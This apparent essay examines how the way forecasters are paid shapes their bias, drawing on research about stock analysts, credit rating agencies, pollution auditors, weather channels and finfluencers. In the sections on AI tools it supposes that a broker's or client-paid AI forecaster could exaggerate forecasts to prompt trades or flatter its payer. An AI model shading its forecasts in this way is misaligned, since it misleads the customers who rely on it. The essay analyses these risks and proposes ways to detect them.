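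Commissions may nevertheless have done more damage overall. *Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?* (Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, 2006) found that analysts at firms with both underwriting and trading income were less optimistic than analysts at brokers that did no underwriting. Optimism was particularly low at the largest underwriters. *HBS Research Shows Wall Street Settlement Flawed*, in Harvard Business School's student newspaper, The Harbus, describes an earlier version of the study, which used forecasts by 4,505 analysts for 5,006 companies from 1998 to 2000. The type of firm was the strongest predictor of optimism, and whether a broker served institutions or private investors seemed to make no difference.

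The two findings are compatible. Michaely and Womack compared banks' advice on their own clients with other firms' advice, while Cowen and her co-authors compared whole firms. Only about 3% of the shares on a typical analyst's list had an underwriting tie to the analyst's employer, but trades in any share on the list could earn commissions. A large bank could be far too optimistic about its few clients and still be less optimistic on average than a small broker that needed trades in every share it covered. The large bank also had a more valuable reputation to lose.

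Reputation seems to keep analysts honest best when readers can soon check their forecasts. Agrawal and Chen (2012) used data on how much of each analyst's employer's revenue came from banking, brokerage and other business. They found that conflicts of interest had no apparent effect on the accuracy or bias of quarterly earnings forecasts, which can be checked within months. Analysts at firms that depended more on brokerage made more optimistic forecasts of long-term growth. They also revised their quarterly forecasts more often, which gives clients more occasions to trade.

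Removing commissions does not by itself produce good forecasts, since in-house forecasters can still face too little penalty for being wrong. *Buy-Side vs. Sell-Side Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (Groysberg, Healy and Chapman, 2008) examined a large fund manager whose analysts wrote for colleagues and had no commissions to earn. From 1997 to 2004 their forecasts were more optimistic and less accurate than those of sell-side analysts, partly because the firm kept poor performers for longer and judged its analysts against different benchmarks.

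### The 2003 settlement

US regulators first acted on investment banking's influence over research. Twelve banks eventually joined a $1.5 billion settlement of 2003 and 2004 over research that helped them win business (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). New rules from the same period limited contact between analysts and bankers and stopped firms from paying analysts for bringing in banking work.

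This was a test of the banking explanation, and the first results supported it. In a 2004 draft that examined recommendations from July 1995 onwards, Madureira found that the settling banks cut their optimistic ratings and that an underwriting relationship no longer predicted optimism.

The settlement left commissions alone, and may even have made them more important, since analysts' employers had lost another way to pay for research. It also required the banks to buy "independent" research and give it to clients alongside their own. Independent meant free of investment banking, so brokers that relied on commissions could qualify. The Harbus points out that Cowen and her co-authors had found analysts at these firms to be the most optimistic.

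Other incentives also outlasted the reform. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who cover banks and so may one day work for a company they cover. Their first earnings forecast of the year for a possible future employer was relatively optimistic. Their last was relatively pessimistic, which helps the company because a low final forecast is easy to beat. The pattern did not appear for banks unlikely to hire them, and it grew stronger after the settlement.

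The reform also led some skilled forecasters to leave. Research published by the Cato Institute found that star analysts became more likely to leave investment banks, and attributes this partly to the loss of banking bonuses, because stars at firms with little or no banking business did not leave in the same way.

The settlement has now ended. On December 5, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to drop the remaining undertakings, subject to court approval (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*). The court granted the request on December 16, according to the Morgan Stanley entry in NYU Law's *Defendant Name*. The banks are still subject to Rule 2241 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The settlement often required a lawyer or compliance officer to chaperone conversations, while Rule 2241 relies on firms' own information barriers and policies, according to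 Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). Rule 2241 still prohibits tying an analyst's pay to particular banking deals, so the change loosens supervision more than it brings back the old way of paying analysts.

### Unbundling in Europe

From January 2018, EU rules known as MiFID II required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading commissions, either from their own profits or from a research budget agreed with clients. Most large managers paid from their own profits, so buying research now reduced their own earnings, whereas before they had used their investors' money.

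If commissions had been supporting research that clients did not much value, unbundling should have reduced the amount of research and improved what was left. Fang and colleagues did find that fewer sell-side analysts covered European companies after the change, and that the quality of the remaining research rose. Fund managers also did more research in-house. There was some evidence that shares became harder to trade, which matters to companies that want to raise money.

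Guo and Mota found that the loss of coverage was concentrated in large companies, although many people had worried about small ones. Forecasts improved both because less accurate analysts dropped out and because those who stayed became more accurate.

Losing a few analysts matters little when many cover the same company, because they read the same company reports and their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the averaging formula given earlier implies that going from 25 analysts to 20 raises the error variance of the average forecast by about 0.25%, while going from three to two raises it by nearly 4%. The cuts fell mostly on large companies, so readers probably lost little.

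In an article for the consultancy Capco, the academics Kenneth Lee, Mark Aleksanyan and Subhash Abhayawansa argue that the reforms unintentionally weakened both sell-side research and corporate broking. Policymakers have largely accepted that argument. Since August 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms that manage client portfolios pay for research and trading together again, and in 2025 it extended the option to pooled funds. The EU had already allowed this in 2021 for research on companies worth less than €1 billion. Its 2024 Listing Act removed the size limit and gave member states until June 2026 to change their laws.

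The reversal is partial, because managers may still pay separately and joint payment comes with conditions. UK managers have to set a research budget and disclose costs to clients, and the EU requires a yearly assessment of the quality and value of the research. A budget could achieve much of what unbundling did. If a fund decides in January what it will spend on research, a phone call that prompts an extra trade in March does not increase that spending, but if the budget grows with trading, the incentive to prompt trades returns.

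Competition from forecasters who earn nothing from trades is another remedy that doesn't require a ban. Jame, Markov and Wolfe studied Estimize, an open platform that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. When Estimize added a company, sell-side analysts' short-term forecasts for it became less biased than those for similar companies. The effect was larger where few analysts had been competing and where Estimize's forecasts were more accurate and less biased. Longer-term forecasts and recommendations, where Estimize did not compete, did not change. This suggests that analysts reduced their bias only where readers could compare their forecasts with Estimize's.

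### AI tools supplied by brokers

Brokers now offer AI research tools much as they offered reports. In March 2025 the US trading app Robinhood announced Cortex, an AI assistant for subscribers to its $5-a-month Gold service, designed to explain why a share price is moving and suggest trades based on a customer's view. Trading brought in more than half of Robinhood's revenue in 2024, much of it from the trading firms that execute customers' orders. If a broker earns 50 cents on each options contract, ten extra contracts a month bring in as much as the subscription.

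Investment banks are using AI in the older business too. In October 2024, Morgan Stanley introduced a tool that lets its staff query the bank's research library. This makes the morning phone call faster and better informed, but if the tool accurately summarizes optimistic reports, its summaries will be optimistic too. To correct this, the tool would also have to compare analysts' past forecasts with what happened and adjust the new ones.

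The direction of the bias may also change. A share analyst gains from optimism because few clients can act on a "sell". But an options customer can bet on a fall as easily as on a rise, and every prediction-market contract has a "yes" and a "no" side. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and the AI tool's best estimate is also 60%. Displaying 60% gives the customer no reason to trade, while 70% is a reason to buy "yes" and 50% a reason to buy "no". A tool that earns money from trades therefore gains by exaggerating its disagreement with the market in either direction. These exaggerations could cancel out in the average forecast, so detecting them would require comparing the tool's forecasts with the market prices at the time to see which came closer to the outcomes.

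Private customers also lack the broker vote, which lets a fund manager reward a careful analyst months later by sending orders to the analyst's firm. Someone with a trading app mostly uses the tool that comes with it. Little evidence has been published so far on whether these tools are biased or make people trade more, so concern about them is based mainly on how human analysts behaved under similar incentives.

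Brokers could easily produce better evidence by giving a tool to a random half of their customers and comparing the two groups' trades and returns. The same method would show which wording or level of confidence prompts the most trading. Human analysts took about a year to respond to what their optimism had earned. A broker with millions of customers could find the version that prompts the most trading within days. If trading is the only result it records, it will keep that version whether or not the forecasts are good.

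## Rating agencies: forecasts paid for by the party being rated

Unlike a stockbroker's analyst, who has to please clients who might trade, a credit rating agency usually has to please the borrower whose chance of default it forecasts, because the borrower pays its fee. This arrangement is *J*, payment from the party being judged. The agencies used to charge investors instead, so researchers can compare forecasts made before and after the change.

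### What a rating forecasts

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three largest agencies, grade borrowers and their bonds on a scale that runs from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. Moody's writes its grades differently. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk.

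S&P and Fitch base their ratings on the probability of default. Moody's uses the expected loss, which also depends on how much lenders would get back. A grade is not a percentage, so it has no Brier score. Researchers instead check whether lower-rated borrowers default more often and whether a grade keeps the same meaning from year to year. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) explains that many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and that insurers need more capital to hold lower-rated bonds. If agencies loosen their standards, these investors take on more risk without breaking any rule.

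Rating errors take a long time to detect. Suppose a grade implies that 1% of its bonds will default within three years, but the true rate is 2%. Someone would have to track about 400 such bonds for three years to have an even chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the borrowers tend to default together.

### Why borrowers came to pay

Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. The usual explanation is free-riding. Investors could get ratings from subscribers without paying, and photocopiers made this easier. Suppose an agency spends $50,000 on rating a bond, and the rating is worth $1,000 to each of 200 investors, or $200,000 in total. If only 30 of them pay $1,000 and the rest get the rating from a friend, the agency takes in $30,000 and stops rating the bond. *Information Acquisition and Rating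 Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that charging investors is efficient if the agency can overcome free-riding. Otherwise the agency produces too little information.

An issuer wants everyone to read its credit rating, and a good one lowers its interest bill, so it will pay for a rating that readers get for free. By contrast, investors pay for most ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* (Lovo and Olivier, 2026) models why the two markets have different customers.

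### S&P before and after 1974

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the ratings the two agencies gave the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's ratings were higher on average. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the change, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

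S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase cut the bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at the time, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before 1974. But if S&P had been correcting for that, it would have had no reason to raise ratings only for those bonds.

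### Shading and shopping

An issuer can get a flattering rating because an agency inflates its rating to win the business. Even if every agency is honest, the issuer can ask several and publish only the most favourable rating. Economists call this kind of selection rating shopping.

The formula for an analyst's optimism, *b* = *k*/2*c*, also fits the inflation of ratings. Here *k* is the business an agency gains by rating one notch higher, and *c* measures how much errors hurt the agency. An agency without rivals has a small *k* because issuers have nowhere else to go, and a rival raises it. If the rival also cuts into the agency's future profits, the agency has less to lose from a damaged reputation, so *c* falls and the bias grows further.

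Shopping needs no bias at all. Suppose three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one notch. Each agency is right on average, but the highest of the three ratings is too high by

3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85 notch

on average. The agencies' errors will overlap in practice, because they read the same accounts. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). An error that all the agencies share moves every rating by the same amount and gives the issuer nothing to choose between.

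| Opinions collected | Bias of the highest, independent errors | Bias of the highest, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

(The figures are in standard deviations of a single opinion's error.)

An AI forecaster's answers also vary from run to run, and the highest of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the model's usual answer. If the runs vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of ten averages about 68% and the highest of a hundred between 72% and 73%, without anyone altering a forecast.

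To correct for shopping, a reader has to know how many agencies the issuer asked. If the issuer asked three, the reader can subtract 0.85 notch. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, cite a similar theoretical result that shopping does no harm if issuers have to disclose every rating they asked for.

Readers can also choose a rule that is harder to exploit. Until 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond index classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. The lower of two unbiased ratings is on average 0.56 notch too low, so the rule offset some rating inflation. From July 2005 the index used the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's. The middle rating is unbiased if every issuer buys all three. But an issuer with one rating just above the investment-grade line and one just below could now buy a Fitch rating in the hope that it would make the bond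 investment grade. Griffin and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that issuers shopped for ratings near that line.

Elsewhere in the corporate bond market, issuers have little room to shop for ratings, because both Moody's and S&P rate almost every bond anyway. Becker and Milbourn found that the two agencies covered more than 99.95% of the bonds that Fitch rated.

### More agencies, higher ratings

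Policymakers had long hoped that more competition would make ratings better. Becker and Milbourn tested this by looking at how ratings from S&P and Moody's changed where Fitch's share of bond ratings rose. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, which made the comparison possible.

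Those ratings moved up towards AAA and became worse at explaining bond yields and predicting default. S&P's speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as its investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Accounting ratios predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that companies there had not become harder to judge. Ratings were higher in industries where Fitch was strong, but individual bonds with a Fitch rating tended to have lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, which does not fit the idea that issuers were shopping for favorable ratings.

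*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) later repeated the test with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. So for ordinary corporate bonds, it is uncertain whether competition between issuer-paid agencies does much harm.

### Structured products

The case against the agencies is much stronger for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds divided into slices. The pool's income goes first to the owners of the safest slice, then to the next, and so on. Agencies usually rated the top slice AAA and had to decide how large it could be. A larger AAA slice let the seller raise more money at a low interest rate, so an agency could favour the seller by allowing a larger slice at the same grade.

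Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs from a leading agency and compared each AAA slice with the size the agency's own model implied. According to their earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), the agency departed from the model in the seller's favour 84% of the time, and the average departure added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA slice. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA slices, the model implied 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. Where the model already implied about 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

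These additions do not look like sincere judgements about things the model left out, because the manager's experience, insurance and other protections did not explain them, and the CDOs with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. The agency also applied a looser standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA slices met only its standard for AA. Counting both the additions and the looser standard, the average AAA slice had the protection of a BBB slice.

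Sellers could easily shop for ratings. They had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. An underwriter that could not agree with an agency could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

Griffin and colleagues tested whether shopping alone could explain the bad ratings. If it did, CDOs with one rating should have done worse than CDOs with two, since a missing rating might mean that the other agency was less generous. But among 2,790 CDOs, those rated only by S&P or only by Moody's did better than those rated by both. Sellers also rarely left a rating out. Of the AAA money rated by either agency, 84.7% was rated by both.

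Moody's and S&P agreed on 96.3% of the money they both rated, even though they disagreed about the risks. On 724 CDOs with detailed data, their estimates of the probability of default differed by 30.3% on average. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's did, S&P granted about 4% more AAA than its own model allowed. The agency that was more pessimistic about a CDO at the start later downgraded it further. At one agency, staff who monitored existing CDOs used less favourable assumptions than colleagues who rated new ones. Each agency seems to have shaded its ratings, selling a worse forecast than the one it had.

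The Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025). Ratings also continued to depart from the models after the crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 8% of the AAA slices of collateralised loan obligations, which are similar to mortgage securities but backed by company loans, did not meet S&P's own modelling criteria.

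### When investors pay

A few agencies still charge investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with one of these, Rapid Ratings. Moody's changed its ratings less often. It was also slower to spot trouble, even after adjusting for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by their risk of default.

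Investor-paid ratings are not always more accurate than issuer-paid ones. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither way of charging makes ratings more accurate, although Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often.

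Investors can also have reasons to want a wrong rating. An investor who owns a bond gains from a high rating, and one who has bet against the company gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports at least three cases in which Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, learned which way a client had bet.

An investor-paid agency may do the most good by making the others more careful. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. According to the CFA Institute's digest (2014), the study covers 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, and S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began its coverage. S&P seemed to react only where Egan-Jones had given a lower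 rating than its own, which suggests that it was worried about looking too generous and was not simply copying. China's issuer-paid agencies also inflated their ratings less after an agency that relies partly on investors' fees began rating Chinese bonds in 2010.

Share analysts, though optimistic themselves, seem to have a similar effect. Griffin and colleagues cite a finding that a company's credit rating rises by half a notch when it loses an analyst. The entry of Estimize, which earned nothing from trades, also made sell-side forecasts less biased. In each case, the agency or analyst faced a rival with a different source of income.

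Some bond buyers already take investor-paid ratings into account. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that buyers demand higher yields when the issuer-paid rating is more favourable than the investor-paid one.

### Reputation as a restraint

The agencies usually reply that inflated ratings would ruin them. In 2007 S&P claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues". This makes sense up to a point, since issuers pay for ratings only while investors believe them.

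Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built a model to find out when the argument works. They concluded that reputation restrains an agency only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Suppose an agency earns *a* a year from ordinary ratings. Each year it also sees one complex product, and it earns a fee *c* if it gives that product AAA. Half of these products deserve AAA. Inflating the rating of a bad one brings in *c* now, with a 5% chance that investors find out. If they do, the agency loses all its future income, worth ten years of honest earnings. Honesty pays if

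0.05 × 10 × (*a* + 0.5*c*) ≥ *c*

which means that *a* must be at least 1.5 times *c*. A boom in complex products raises *c* and leaves *a* where it was, so an agency that was honest before the boom may stop being honest during it.

Mathis and colleagues also found that in such a boom, an agency with a good enough reputation inflates its ratings every time. Its reputation can survive an early failure because investors will blame it on bad luck. The share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA did rise over the eight years before their study, as the model would predict, but the mortgage market was changing in other ways too.

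An agency's concern for its reputation also has to affect the incentives of the analysts who write its ratings. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts and less likely to promote those who downgraded companies often. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. Analysts whose rating changes moved the market were also more likely to be promoted, unless the market's reaction was large and negative. Moody's rewarded accuracy, but it rewarded analysts less for being right about bad news.

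### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the incentive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Dishonest auditors could already lose their licence, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

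Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work;
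- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning;
- from the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut such reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory was not choosing and paying them. In response, the factories reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut the most.

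The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a credit rating, because an engineer can repeat the reading within a couple of weeks, while a default may be years away.

### Assigned ratings in the United States

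In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed something similar for ratings. HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* reported that sellers of complex products would submit them to a board under the SEC, which would pick the agency. The board would consider a lottery as one method. Agencies would have had no reason to please the seller in the hope of more work, and the seller could not have shopped for the first rating. Mathis and colleagues had already suggested a "platform-pays" system, in which a central body collects the fee and chooses the agency.

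Congress passed a weaker version that left much to the SEC's discretion. The law, in *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, requires the SEC to study the matter and then set up an assignment system as it "determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC's staff wrote the study, and in May 2013 the agency held a *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on assignment and on alternatives such as encouraging ratings that the issuer had not asked for. It never set up the system. The House Financial Services Committee's draft *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* of April 2022 would have revived the idea and extended it to ordinary corporate bonds.

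SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, whose members include the banks that sell these products, argued against assignment after the roundtable. SIFMA's *The SEC's Credit Ratings Roundtable* accepts that issuer payment creates conflicts of interest but points out that every other model does too. Still, under assignment, an agency that gets its share of the work whatever it writes has little reason to work hard. The Gujarat experiment addressed this problem with repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy. Franken's board would have had to evaluate every agency, including the accuracy of its ratings, at least once a year, though a year is a short time for judging forecasts of default.

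### Ratings that few people see

Much of the debt that companies now raise privately carries a private letter rating, which the agency gives only to the issuer and its lenders. Insurers use these ratings to work out how much capital they need. A lender that needs a good rating for this purpose may want a generous one as much as the borrower does.

Private ratings also remove most of the restraints described above. An investor-paid agency cannot embarrass a rival whose rating it has never seen, and outsiders cannot run the test that Becker and Milbourn ran. The chance of discovery in the reputation calculation also falls below 5%. If it were 2%, the agency's ordinary income would have to be 4.5 times the fee for the complex product, three times as much as at 5%.

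### AI forecasts that the subject pays for

A drug company might commission an AI forecast of its chance of regulatory approval and show it to investors. A ministry might pay for a forecast of how many jobs its tax cut will create. A company might also sponsor questions about itself on a forecasting site. In each case the subject of the forecast pays for it, just as a bond issuer pays for its own rating. There does not yet seem to be a documented case of an AI forecasting firm skewing a result to favor such a customer. The contracts would usually be private, so a case could go unnoticed for a long time.

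Sponsored questions are open to abuse even if every forecast is honest. Suppose forecasters give a carmaker a 90% chance of selling 400,000 electric cars next year and a 40% chance of selling 500,000. If the carmaker can choose which question to sponsor, it will probably choose the one about 400,000 cars and advertise the 90%.

With commissioned AI forecasts, a bigger worry than the forecaster shading its answer is the buyer shopping for a favorable one. A bond issuer can ask three big agencies for a rating and has to pay each of them. A company can run a general-purpose model a hundred times for very little money, and the firm that built the model may not know. That firm gains nothing from a flattering answer, so it has no reason to shade the forecast.

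The company can also change what the model reads. CDO sellers used the rating software to adjust their deals, and a company could rewrite its product description until the forecast improved. The new description might contain real information, but after a thousand attempts much of the improvement would be luck.

Unlike a credit rating, an AI forecast is quick to check for this kind of selection if the customer has to disclose the model, its version and the material it read, because someone else can run it again. In the example above, where the runs vary around 60% and the customer published the best of ten at 68%, the average of ten new runs would be within about 3 points of 60% 95% of the time. A single run published without selection would come out at 68% or higher about one time in eighteen, so the check would not prove that the customer had picked the number, but it would give the reader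 a better forecast.

Detecting a bias from the model's training takes a second forecaster with a different source of income, or a comparison with what happened, because every rerun of the model would share the bias. The ministry's tax cut is a causal question, so comparing the forecast with the outcome cannot settle it. The Gujarat method could still help there. A parliament could draw the forecaster by lot, pay it from a common fund, and have a second forecaster repeat a fifth of the work.

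## Forecasts paid for by attention

Many forecasts are free to readers because advertisers, sponsors or venues pay to reach the audience. An economist may earn nothing for a newspaper forecast but win clients because the paper printed it. This income is *A* in the terms above.

People who earn *A* do best with forecasts that an audience notices, likes and comes back to check. Frequent revisions help bring people back, since each one is a new reason to look. But an honest forecast should move only a limited amount. As with market prices, the squares of all its changes should add up, on average, to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. A forecast that moves 5 points a day reaches that total in 100 days. If a website's forecasts typically move that much for 200 days, their squared changes add up to about twice what the news can justify.

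### Economists who want to be quoted

A forecaster who knows the most likely outcome may still gain by predicting something else. Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999) models economists who all have the same information and whose employers pay them for accuracy and publicity. The publicity goes to whoever predicts the right number, and economists who predict the same number share it.

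Suppose 20 economists agree that next year's growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 5% chance each of being 0% or 4%. The publicity is shared by those who predict correctly. If they all predict 2%, each can expect 2% of the publicity. One who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. If only publicity matters, they keep switching until eight predict 2%, five predict 1%, five predict 3%, and one each predicts 0% and 4%. Each can then expect 5% of the publicity, and nobody gains by switching. The economists appear to disagree, although they all assign the same probabilities to next year's growth.

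If employers also penalise errors, the forecasts bunch together. The number of economists who choose a forecast at distance *x* from the expected value is

*n*(*x*) = *V* *f*(*x*) / (*h* + *r* *x*²)

where *f*(*x*) is the probability of that outcome, *V* is the value of the publicity, and *r* measures how much employers care about accuracy relative to publicity. The constant *h* makes the numbers add up to the total number of economists. A higher *r* draws forecasts towards the middle.

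Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from press coverage, differed by 0.82 points and also made the largest errors. But the type of firm explained only 10% of the variation in these differences. People who start forecasting firms may also be more confident in unusual views than people who work for a carmaker, and the data cannot fully separate that explanation from publicity-seeking.

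The average forecast stayed accurate. Over the whole period, it beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. In the example with 20 economists, the average is exactly 2%. Readers can remove most of the distortion by averaging the forecasts, but only if they see all of them and not just the one that made the headlines.

### Rain that viewers forgive

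Audiences can also push forecasts in one direction if they mind one kind of error more than another. In an article excerpted in the blog post *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver wrote that people forgive a forecast of rain when the day turns out fine but blame the forecaster when unpredicted rain spoils a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that a forecast with no bias towards rain would cause the channel problems.

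*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found this bias in about 169,000 of the channel's forecasts, covering 42 places in the United States over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but the channel's most common same-day forecast was 20%. Someone who cancels a picnic at a 10% risk of rain would have cancelled on all of those days, although the average risk was about half that.

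Bickel and Kim blame the forecasting software rather than any commercial motive. The channel's meteorologists changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the probability to fit. The program seems to have treated nearly all probabilities below 30% as the same dry forecast. Rose, who helped Bickel and Kim understand the system, is also the source for the commercial explanation. Both explanations could be true, since a fault that makes the software forecast too much rain may survive for years if few viewers complain about it. Still, the evidence for a commercial motive is mostly one executive's remark.

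The channel's longest forecasts, for eight and nine days ahead, had larger squared errors than someone would have made by always quoting the average frequency of rain. They also rarely gave a 50% chance of rain, the figure that sounds most indecisive. Of 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 gave 60% and only 95 gave 50%. Meteorologists rarely edited these forecasts, so the software probably produced the pattern. The channel may have published forecasts this far ahead because a ten-day forecast gives people more to look at than a six-day one.

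Local television seems to have had similar priorities. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes a 220-day study of stations in Kansas City, in which one manager said that "presentation takes precedence over accuracy" when hiring meteorologists. Every manager and meteorologist said that accuracy mattered, but none could describe any steps they had taken to measure it.

### Popular accounts with poor records

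Weather forecasters at least keep their jobs for reasons other than popularity. On social media, anyone can forecast, and a forecaster's audience depends on who chooses to follow. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) studies 72 million posts made between July 2013 and January 2017 by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for opinions about shares.

For each post that was clearly positive or negative, the researchers measured how the share performed over the next 20 trading days, allowing for its risk. They then used a statistical model to separate skill from luck:

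| Type of user | Share of users | Monthly return from following their advice, relative to shares of similar risk |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | up to +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0% |
| "Antiskilled" | 55% | −2.3% |

The researchers counted followers in February 2018, after the posts in the study ended. Users with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. Users with ten times as many posts were also 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. Antiskilled users tended to be optimistic and to praise shares that had just risen, while skilled users more often went against the recent trend.

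Followers are only a stand-in for money here, because the study has no data on what users earned. The average user had 1,037 followers but the median user had 10, so the results describe hobbyists better than celebrities. The model's estimates are also more reliable for the whole group than for individuals, and it could identify fewer than 3% of users as unambiguously skilled.

That last problem may explain why followers chose badly. The median user's measured monthly return had a standard error of 2.86 percentage points, larger than the difference between a good adviser and a useless one. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that followers could have learned something from posting habits, but followers would have had to know that frequent, cheerful posts were a bad sign. Editing may work better. In a study they cite, 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, a site with editorial standards, predicted returns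 correctly.

### How market prices reach the public

Prediction market prices now reach most people through companies that earn money from an audience. Kalshi pays CNBC a fee for each viewer who becomes a customer, whether or not the price on the screen was right. A viewer who learns that the Fed is 95% likely to raise rates can make only 5 cents on a 95-cent bet, before fees. A contract that has tripled in a week is a better reason to open an account, so a referral fee rewards a newsroom for choosing markets that look exciting.

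Sponsorship, such as Kalshi's deal with CBS, buys a place in the coverage and doesn't depend on accuracy. Google Finance announced in November 2025 that it would show prices from both Kalshi and Polymarket. A search company makes money when people come back to look, so a price that moves often is worth more to it than one that stays at 95%.

Intercontinental Exchange, a large investor in Polymarket, also sells Polymarket's data to financial firms. These customers trade for a living and can check prices against outcomes, so they might not renew if errors persisted. But a trader may buy price data they think is wrong, because it can help them predict what other people will do. Nechepurenko argues that a well-known price influences donors, journalists and officials because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. After the June 2024 presidential debate, the market price for President Biden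 withdrawing rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day, so people in politics could react to the price as well as the debate.

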